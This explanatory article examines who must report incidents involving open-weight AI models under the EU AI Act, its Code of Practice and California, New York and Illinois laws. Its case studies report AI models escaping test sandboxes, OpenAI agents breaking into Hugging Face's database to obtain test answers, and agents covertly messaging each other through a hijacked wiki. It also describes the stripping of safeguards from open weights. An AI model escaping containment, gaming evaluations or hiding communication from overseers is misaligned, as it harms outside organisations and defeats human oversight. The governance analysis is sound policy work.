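# Reporting obligations for open-weight AI models: who notifies regulators when a model cannot be recalled

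## What open-weight models and incident reports are

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, are available for anyone to download, run and alter. An incident report is a notice to an authority that an AI system has caused serious harm or, under some rules, nearly caused it. The European Union and several American states now require AI developers to file such reports. Developers are well placed to comply when they keep a model on their own servers, because they can monitor how people use it and can change or withdraw it. They cannot do this for copies of an open-weight model that other people run.

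### The Kimi K3 case

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 without the weights. A week later, the British and American government testing bodies, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), said in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the weights were expected on 27 July. Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that the company put the full weights on Hugging Face, a site that stores models for download, on 27 July.

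On 6 August Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity research firm, announced that K3 had left a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, while the firm was testing it. Frontier described the event in its own post, and Wired was the first outlet to report it, according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). Moonshot did not immediately comment to Reuters, according to the agency's report in Asharq Al-Awsat, *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*.

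Nobody has shown that K3 caused any harm. Chivers (2026), in *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints*, pointed out that K3 made no attempt to break into other systems once it was out. The event's significance is also disputed. AISI, which wrote the sandbox software and gives it away free, had no part in the test. Its representative told Bloomberg, in a story that Insurance Journal (2026) carried, that Frontier had offered no evidence for its claims and that the trouble came from the firm's own set-up. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has a machine-written entry on the case, *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), which classes it as a "hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to harm, and not as an "incident".

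So this was at most a near miss, and even that is disputed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed escapes by their own models in the preceding weeks, some of them much worse because the models went on to hack outside organisations. In the K3 case, a third party reported the result, and it did not need Moonshot's help to run the test. If a firm ran the same test on downloaded weights and did not disclose the result, Moonshot would have no way of finding out.

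### From the developer to the victim

Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's output for a given input. A closed developer keeps them private and sells access through a website or an API, an interface that lets other software send requests. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains that many models people call "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers publish the weights but not the training code and data.

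The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, listed the consequences of publishing a model's weights in a 2024 report. Other people can customise the model for far less than it cost to train. The developer can no longer see or control the model's users. Users can run the model on their own or rented machines without sending any data back, which is a large part of the attraction for a hospital or a bank. This independence from the developer creates both the benefits and the problems. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that when Hugging Face was investigating an attack on its own systems in July 2026, the safeguards of American closed models hindered the analysis, so it turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

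Between the original developer and the person harmed there can be four other parties, each with a partial view.

| Actor | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Traffic on its own service; download counts; names, if it asks for them | Its own service, its own listing, the next version |
| Downstream modifier (alters the weights, for example by further training) | Its own changes and tests | The weights themselves, safeguards included |
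| Weight repository (stores weights for download) | Who uploads what, and how often people download it | Whether the files stay up, and on what terms |
| Inference host (runs the model and sells access) | Its customers, and whatever requests and outputs it logs | Filters, customer accounts, whether to offer the model at all |
| Deployer (uses the model in its own activity) | How the model behaves in that activity | Settings, safeguards, the choice of model |
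| Victim | The damage, and traces on its own systems | Its own defences |

One organisation can hold several of these roles. Moonshot is both developer and host for customers who use its own service. A person who downloads a model, retrains it and runs it at home is both modifier and deployer. No host is involved, so nobody else sees what the model does until it affects a victim.

The original developer sees less of how its model is used than the table might suggest. Some developers ask for contact details and agreement to a use policy before a download. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on sexual-abuse imagery, notes that this only records who obtained the model. It cannot constrain what they do next. Legitimate use can also bypass the developer. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI tested GLM-5.2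 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in long simulated cyberattacks without using the developers' own services. Neither Z.ai nor DeepSeek could have spotted those runs in its logs, and a real attacker could avoid the developers' services too.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count thousands of open-weight text models that modifiers have retrained specifically to disable safeguards. This retraining takes some skill, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, observe that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the unsafe version for ordinary users to download.

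The K3 weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, and few people own machines that could run a model that large. The NTIA expected large and heavily used models to depend more on commercial data centres than small ones do. If that holds, hosts will see a good deal of how people use the strongest open models but very little of how they use small ones.

### Why deletion is not recall

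Recalling a model would mean getting back or disabling the copies that others already have. Deleting it from a repository only stops new downloads from that page. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional", meaning that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If OpenAI stopped offering that model, existing copies would still work.

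The best-documented attempt to withdraw an open-weight model came in mid-April 2024, when a Microsoft research team released WizardLM-2, a language model it described as its most advanced, and took the weights down within hours. Posting on Hugging Face as WizardLM, the team apologised for accidentally missing toxicity testing, a required step before release, and promised to put the model back once it had finished the test. 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* that several people had by then downloaded the weights and uploaded them again to GitHub and Hugging Face. The team had published the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to redistribute it, so those people had a good case that they were within their rights.

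More than two years later, in July 2026, one of those copies, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, still showed 9,808 downloads for the preceding month. People could also pay to use the model without running it themselves through OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers to inference hosts. In October 2026, OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* page offered it at $0.62 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). According to OpenRouter, no host there has served the model since 18 November 2026. This closed one commercial route to the model but did not affect copies on private disks.

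Repositories may have had little reason to hunt down copies of WizardLM-2, which was untested but had not been shown to be dangerous. They might try harder to remove a model with proven victims, but a later case is not encouraging. In 2025 Microsoft released the text-to-speech part of *VibeVoice*, a family of speech models, and removed its code eleven days later after finding that people were using it in ways that did not fit its stated purpose. Microsoft acted quickly by ordinary standards, but a volunteer had uploaded a copy of the largest version's weights the day before the removal. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* mirror now offers those weights with the missing code restored.

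### What incident reports are for, and what they need

Pre-release tests catch the failures that testers think to look for, and incident reports are meant to cover the rest. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) gives the purposes of these reports as finding causes, holding someone to account and making a repeat less likely. It also finds little agreement on what an incident is. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts events that nearly caused harm, but the OECD's definition and, broadly, the EU's legal definition of a "serious incident" require that harm has occurred. Other high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, because a near miss can reveal the same fault as an accident without the casualties. AI has no widely adopted equivalent, so a case like K3 can fall outside a reporting duty altogether, regardless of who has that duty.

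A reporting duty works only if someone notices the event, someone links it to a particular model, someone is obliged to report it, and the authority that receives the report can act on it. Open release makes it harder to notice events, link them to a model, and act on reports. The legal obligation can remain, but it may fall on a party that doesn't know the event happened.

A closed provider has several ways to notice incidents. Filters screen requests and answers, slower classifiers re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic log reviews look for patterns that both missed. Even so, many incidents escape automated monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. When someone runs a model privately, the provider's monitoring is absent and only people can notice an incident. This matters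 less when the target is a company, which has its own logs whatever model the attacker used. Willison recounts that the first public hint of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which turned out to involve OpenAI's closed models, came from Hugging Face's own blog. But when someone generates abusive images at home, or plans an attack that has not yet happened, no victim has anything to notice. Any competent outsider can test an open-weight model, which adds observers, but they see only what the model does in their own tests, not what strangers do with it.

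Linking an attack to a particular model is harder when the model's weights are open. The developer of a closed model can search its records for the account used and the time of the attack. With an open-weight model there may be no records, and people in several countries may have shared and modified the weights. Victims can rarely tell which model was used. At the end of November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told members of parliament that a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had been "enabled using AI tools". He based this on the speed and nature of the activity, and Asharq Al-Awsat's account of his remarks does not name a model. A government department with AISI's help could evidently recognise that AI was involved before it could, or would, say publicly whose AI it was. Methods exist for tracing outputs to a model, but people who hold the weights can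 often remove the markers these methods rely on.

Rules and standards usually make the organisations that develop, provide or deploy AI responsible for monitoring it, which makes sense when those organisations hold the evidence. With open-weight models, the evidence may instead be held by a host, a victim or an outside researcher. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* argues that model cards, the documents that describe a model to its users, can pass on information but cannot divide responsibility between upstream and downstream parties. Tse and colleagues leave open the question of who is responsible for a model that someone has modified for harmful purposes after release. This admission is notable because Z.ai, one of the leading open-weight developers, co-wrote their framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

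An authority that learns of a fault in a closed model can press the developer to fix it, and the fix reaches every user at once. A fix to an open-weight model reaches only those who choose to install it, and someone who wants to keep the fault will not. AISI describes the options to monitor use, improve safeguards and withdraw the model as "lost permanently" on release. After 6 August 2026, a regulator worried about K3 could have asked Moonshot for a safer version, but that would not have changed any copy already downloaded since 27 July.

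## What EU law asks of an open-weight developer

If any European rule obliged Moonshot to tell regulators about K3's escape, it was Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which broadly means anyone who develops one of the most capable models and places it on the EU market under their own name. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises such models) and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The wording reproduced in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* requires them to report "without undue delay", whether or not the model's weights are public.

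The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition: an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm adds that many of these terms are vague or undefined. For models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the same list and add serious cybersecurity breaches. The guidelines bind nobody, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. (Article 73 of the Act creates a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems.)

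### Where the open-source exemptions stop

As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model with about a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, typically reaches that figure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk tier once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times as many. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A developer that expects its model to exceed the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for one.

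Open-source developers get two exemptions. Article 53(2) frees them from drawing up technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, and Article 54(6) frees those outside the EU from appointing a representative inside it. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights with information about the model's architecture and use, charge nothing, and choose a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model.

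Both provisions exclude systemic-risk models. Lawmakers made the concessions because they thought a developer who publishes all this is already highly transparent to outsiders, so extra paperwork would add little. That reasoning helps to explain the exclusion, because the published material does not show what went wrong in a hospital or a power station a year later. Article 55 also has no open-source exemption of its own, so the developer of a systemic-risk model has the same incident duty whether or not it publishes the weights.

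Article 55 does not cover models below the systemic-risk tier. If a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations contributed to a death, the article would not require its developer to report to the AI Office unless the Commission had designated the model. This gap exists for closed models too, but it is wider for open ones because open-source developers outside the EU do not need a representative there, as closed developers do. The AI Office may therefore have nobody in the EU to ask about an open model.

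Some models that cause trouble are not general-purpose. The European Commission gives the example of a model that only turns text into speech, which stays outside the category even if its training took 10^24 operations. The text-to-speech part of Microsoft's VibeVoice would probably also be outside it.

Training compute can also understate what an open model can do. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the guidelines do not require the developer to count the compute used to train the stronger model. A distilled model can therefore stay under 10^25 operations while gaining much of the stronger model's ability. Its developer may voluntarily adopt the commitments for systemic-risk models. Otherwise, the AI Office would have to notice the model and the Commission would have to designate it.

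### What a report contains and when it is due

The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets reporting deadlines in days, which the Act does not. Providers can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. In Commitment 9, signatories promise an initial report by a deadline that depends on the kind of harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
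|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

Each deadline runs from the day the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the harm. The signatory has to report, even without proof, if it suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood", and the link may be indirect.

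An open-weight developer will usually learn of its model's involvement in an incident from somebody else, perhaps months later, and until then it has missed no deadline. But signatories to the Code undertake to review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to consider the monitoring methods listed in Measure 3.5. They also undertake to make it easier for modifiers, users and other third parties to report incidents, either to them or to the authorities, though those third parties have not promised to do so.

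The initial report has seven parts:

- when the incident started and ended
- the harm and the victims
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the evidence of its involvement
- what the signatory has done or plans to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

Signatories give this information to the best of their knowledge and record what they do not yet have. While the incident is unresolved, they send an update at least every four weeks. They submit a final report within 60 days of resolution. It adds a root cause analysis and any related patterns from the signatory's monitoring, such as data on near misses.

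Open weights cause the most difficulty in the root-cause analysis, which has to describe the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them, and any safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed. If the model ran on a stranger's machine, the inputs and outputs are on that machine, and the stranger may be the attacker. An open-weight developer could write a decent initial report from press coverage and a victim's forensic findings. But in many cases it would have to leave much of the root-cause analysis blank, and that is the part most likely to help prevent a repeat.

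Near misses appear in this scheme only as supporting data for a serious incident, and the Code sets no deadline for reporting one.

### Signatories and everyone else

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Google, Mistral and OpenAI have all published open-weight models, so the Code already covers some open-weight developers. Meta, at the time a leading publisher of open weights, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

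A company that does not sign the Code is still bound by Article 55. The European Commission expects it to show by other adequate means that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's and explaining the gaps. It may also receive more requests for information than a signatory would. If it faces a fine, it cannot cite commitments under the Code as a mitigating factor.

A developer that does not sign the Code avoids its fixed deadlines. A signatory that reports a cyberattack on the eighth day has missed a deadline it agreed to, while a non-signatory would have to argue that eight days was "without undue delay", and might succeed. The Commission could narrow this difference by approving the Code through an implementing act, a binding measure that would give it general validity across the EU.

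### How the Code's definitions fit open weights

In the Code, the EU AI Office defines post-market monitoring as running from the day a model goes on the market until its "retirement" from being made available there. People can keep using an open-weight model after that point, and the text allows both a narrow and a broad reading of when it comes. Had these rules applied to WizardLM-2, the narrow reading would have let Microsoft stop monitoring within hours of release, although one copy still had thousands of downloads a month two years later. On the broad reading, a model stays on the market for as long as anyone supplies it commercially in the EU, so the original developer might have to monitor it indefinitely.

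The reporting duty seems to last longer than the monitoring duty. Commitment 9 applies "along the entire model lifecycle", which the European Commission takes to include a model's development, its time on the market and its use. A developer that had deleted its weights would therefore still have to report a serious incident it learned of and check the press and the incident databases, but on the narrow reading it could drop the rest of its monitoring. This gives a developer with a troublesome open model a modest incentive to delete the listing, because doing so looks responsible and reduces what the developer is obliged to find out.

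The definition of a "resolved" incident causes a different problem. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. An open-weight developer's obvious corrective measure is to release a safer successor. Moonshot has since shown what one might look like. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company cut hacking data before releasing the new model's weights. A signatory that did the same after a serious incident would have adopted a corrective measure, but every copy of the old model would work exactly as before.

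A lenient regulator could accept that as resolution, because the definition depends on what the signatory has adopted. The four-weekly updates would then stop and the 60-day period for the final report would begin. A strict regulator could argue that the words "if possible" qualify only the duty to rectify harm, and that a risk still present in thousands of copies has not been mitigated. An incident with an open model might then never be resolved. The developer would have to send thirteen updates a year, most with nothing new to report, and the final report with the root-cause analysis would never fall due. Neither result is much use to the AI Office, but the lenient one at least produces a final report.

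Commitment 6, which covers the protection of weights against theft, ends when the developer makes the weights publicly available for download. This is sensible, since guarding the weights serves no purpose once anyone can download them. The commitment also exempts any model less capable than at least one model with public weights, so each strong open release can free the developers of weaker closed models from it. The drafters considered public release and ended the security commitment at that point, but they put no such limit on incident reporting in Commitment 9.

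### Who counts as the provider

If a developer uploads a model to a repository that another company runs, the European Commission regards the developer as the provider. Storing the files does not make the repository a provider. This holds even if the download is free or the developer is based outside the EU, as long as the developer supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity. Hugging Face therefore had no duty under Article 55 for the K3 weights on its site. Volunteers who re-upload a deleted model are probably not providers either. The Act ties that role to developing a model, or having it developed, and to supplying it on the EU market for the first time, and these volunteers have done neither.

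Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version. In the Commission's view this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. To make this easier to check, the guidelines offer an indicator: the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the line is

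(1/3) × 3 × 10^25 = 10^25 operations.

A fine-tune, meaning a comparatively short round of further training, might take 10^21 operations. That is 0.01% of the 10^25 line, so a modifier would need ten thousand such fine-tunes to reach it. If the original is a systemic-risk model and modifiers neither know nor can estimate how much compute trained it, they use a third of 10^25 instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The same fine-tune is 0.03% of that.

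The European Commission uses a relative threshold because a given modification takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, and a fixed threshold would treat the two unequally. It also concedes that few modifications may currently meet the threshold, which it describes as primarily forward-looking. But removing a model's safeguards takes little compute and can change its risks a great deal. A modifier who strips the safeguards from a systemic-risk model arguably meets the Commission's principle while using thousands of times less compute than the threshold. The guidelines present the one-third threshold as indicative, so the AI Office could still treat that person as a provider, though few modifiers would expect this from reading the guidelines.

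If the modifier is not a provider, the duty to report an incident with the modified model probably stays with the original developer. The Code requires a report when the signatory's model led to the harm even indirectly, and its glossary counts use by other people as use of the model. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how modifications above it change the systemic risk. This suggests that the Commission expects the original provider to foresee the effects of smaller changes, presumably including the removal of safeguards. A developer could argue instead that a version stripped of its safeguards and retrained is no longer its model. That argument has some support in the guidelines, where the Commission notes that "different considerations apply" to a model's lifecycle when another actor modifies it.

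Anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model enough to count as the provider of a new model must meet all the obligations in Article 55, including notifying the Commission of the new model and reporting serious incidents involving it.

A developer can also avoid being the provider altogether. If it excludes the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", and another company builds the model into a product for that market, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider. This makes sense for a supplier that chooses its customers, but an open-weight developer's exclusion might amount to one sentence in a licence, while anyone in Europe could still download the files. The Commission's guidelines do not settle whether a licence term would be enough. A European company that used the model anyway would then have to report incidents involving a model it had not trained and might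 know little about. If an attacker used the model, the developer would have no duty under Article 55 to report the attack, and in practice the attacker would have no duty to report it either.

### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

The best-known test of Article 55 so far involved closed models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and how OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were behind the attack. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been measuring their ability to carry out cyberattacks, with the usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that restricted their network access. The models got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's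 production database to find the answers to the test.

Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, while OpenAI's team found anomalous activity on its own side. It took both companies to connect the attack with the models. OpenAI then deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access to it. If the agent had been running on downloaded weights, the developer could not have taken any of these steps.

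Even with full records, it is hard to say when a company becomes "aware". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The alert came before the breach, so it cannot have started the five-day reporting period, but it shows that a developer can have a relevant warning for weeks without drawing the conclusion that would oblige it to report.

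Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, write that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. They argue that the Act made the breach reportable but that future incidents may fall outside the reporting duty. The formal report that the Commission has publicly confirmed is about a different event, in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the agents used about 18,000 posts over two months to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers revealed the takeover.

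On 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent a report, according to *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026). He would not give the date, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, the Commission told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe a reportable incident has to be. The wiki takeover caused no measurable harm, and The Next Web pointed out that unintended behaviour without concrete consequences has no obvious reporting deadline.

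It is also unclear whether the Act applied to the breach. It exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the prototype. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". He added that the Act would need an update if the exemption did cover models that escape from testing.

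This argument is much harder for open-weight developers to make. The European Commission gives the first upload to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market, so after that upload the developer can hardly claim that the model is still in testing. An open-weight developer's legal position is therefore clearer than OpenAI's was in July, but the developer would have much more trouble than OpenAI finding out what its model did.

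### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models and require corrective measures, and in serious cases it can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web notes that the Commission can also fine a company for supplying incomplete information. By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, according to MLex.

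Publicly known EU action has concerned closed developers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' account, reports that a recent Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three of these organisations. The AI Office had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient. Its requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. An open-weight developer could answer the monitoring question for its own service, but could say little about copies that other people run.

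Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Closed developers will have retired some of those models by then, so for those models the delay will have made little difference to the AI Office, but open weights from the same years will still be in circulation.

### Kimi K3 under these rules

The EU's rules probably required no report on K3's escape. Unless Moonshot had excluded the EU, it was the provider, and the model was on the market when Frontier announced its result. K3 likely belongs in the systemic-risk tier, but this is not established. Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026) gave K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters and relayed Moonshot's statement that its performance approached that of Anthropic's Fable. A model that size would pass 10^25 operations after about 600 billion tokens of training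 text, a small amount by current standards, using a common estimate of six operations per parameter per token. But many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, which raises the amount of text needed. Even if K3 qualified, its escape was at most a near miss, for which the Code sets no deadline. If K3 had gone on to break into another company, as OpenAI's models did, a signatory in Moonshot's place would have had five days to report the break-in after learning of it. If the signatory had learned of it from Frontier's announcement on 6 August, the initial report would have been due by 11 August. The signatory could have drawn most of that report from Frontier's post, but it would have had to ask Frontier for the inputs and outputs behind the escape, and Frontier had no duty under Article 55 or the Code to provide them.

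## What American and Chinese rules ask

When Frontier announced K3's escape on 6 August 2026, only one of America's three state laws on frontier AI was in force. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require developers to report a "critical safety incident" to a state authority, and according to Arnold and Llerena, they define the term identically. How California applies its law will therefore matter in other states too, and Ziosi expects it to affect AI governance around the world (*Trust but Verify*, 2026).

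### Who reports, to whom and by when

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places the duty on "frontier developers", meaning people or companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning they add later. That threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to belong in the EU's strictest tier but would fall outside all three state laws. As in the EU, distillation can keep a capable open-weight model below the threshold, because the rule for counting operations does not mention the stronger model's compute.

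The legislators recognized part of this problem, writing in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and may then need further legislation. For now, California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with such models but do not require it.

All frontier developers must report, but the penalties apply only to "large" ones, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that trains a very large open-weight model on investors' money therefore must report but faces no fine under these laws if it doesn't.

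New York and Illinois kept California's categories of developer but changed the deadlines, recipients and penalties. The table compares California's SB 53 with New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
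| Report due | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that it occurred | 72 hours after having facts to reasonably believe that it occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
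| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First annual summary of reports | 2027 | 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

When there is an imminent risk to life, the 24-hour notice goes to the appropriate authority for the incident, such as the police. The Illinois penalties come from the engrossed bill, an earlier version of the text from the Illinois General Assembly. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the act's start date.

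The difference between "discovering" an incident and reasonably believing that one occurred matters more to an open-weight developer than to a closed one. Suppose a journalist sends a developer persuasive evidence on 1 June 2027 that a downloaded copy of its model caused a reportable death. In New York and Illinois, the report would be due by 4 June. In California, the developer could argue that the 15-day period began only when it confirmed the story, which may take weeks when someone else holds the logs. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) compares California's deadlines with those in the EU's Code of Practice, which allows ten days to report any death that a model led to.

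California's report form has only four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Arnold and Llerena criticise the state laws for requiring so little information. An open-weight developer could easily complete the form from a newspaper article, but the authority would then learn little beyond what the article had reported. New York's office can require more, including information after the incident. All three states exempt the reports from their public-records laws, so a host running the same model might learn of the incident only from an anonymised annual summary, if at all.

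Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents in all three states. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal that takes confidential reports from developers and the public. For open-weight models, public reports may be more useful than developers' reports, since a victim or an outside tester is likely to know about an incident first. But nobody outside the developer has to report, and the authorities must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's.

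These laws probably apply to foreign developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers based in California and so may apply outside the state. New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. An open-weight model could meet that test if one person in the state runs a copy, even if the developer has never done business there. Even where the laws apply, it may be hard to collect a fine from a company in Beijing.

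New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a named contact before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The authority then at least knows whom to contact at the developer when a copy run by someone else causes problems.

### What happens when someone else modifies the model

Publishing weights is plainly deployment under the state laws. To "deploy" a frontier model means making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", and an open release allows all of these. The definition excludes a model that the developer shares primarily so that others can develop or evaluate it. Illinois adds "researching" to that exception, so a developer might publish weights under a research-only licence and claim it had deployed nothing. That argument would be weak if anyone could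 download the files and most people used them for other purposes.

Even if the argument succeeded, the developer would still have to report incidents. The duty covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to" one of its frontier models, whether or not the model is deployed, and it continues after the developer takes a model down. A developer that deleted its weights, as Microsoft did with WizardLM-2, would still have to report a qualifying incident involving a surviving copy once it found out. Deployment matters more for the transparency report that a developer must publish with a new model, and for the definition of catastrophic risk.

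The three laws have nothing like the EU's one-third rule for deciding when a modifier takes over the original developer's duties. In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. Someone who takes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^21 has personally used a hundred-thousandth of the required amount, so on the natural reading they are not a frontier developer. Illinois's definition is a little looser, covering anyone who trains a frontier model using computing power that meets the specifications, which count the original training run. A regulator could try to use that wording to cover modifiers, but it would then have to treat thousands of hobbyists as frontier developers.

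If the modifier has no duty to report, only the original developer could have one. The laws do not specify whether a model still counts as one of the developer's "own" frontier models after someone else has removed its safeguards and retrained it. The definition of deployment expressly includes making a model available for modification, so the legislators must have expected modified copies. It would also be odd if the most common way of making an open-weight model dangerous ended its developer's duty to report. A developer would probably still argue that the modified version is not its model. The RAISE Act lets a large developer argue that another person is responsible for the harm, which may help it in a dispute over liability but doesn't excuse a failure to report.

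### The four kinds of incident

A critical safety incident is one of the following:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

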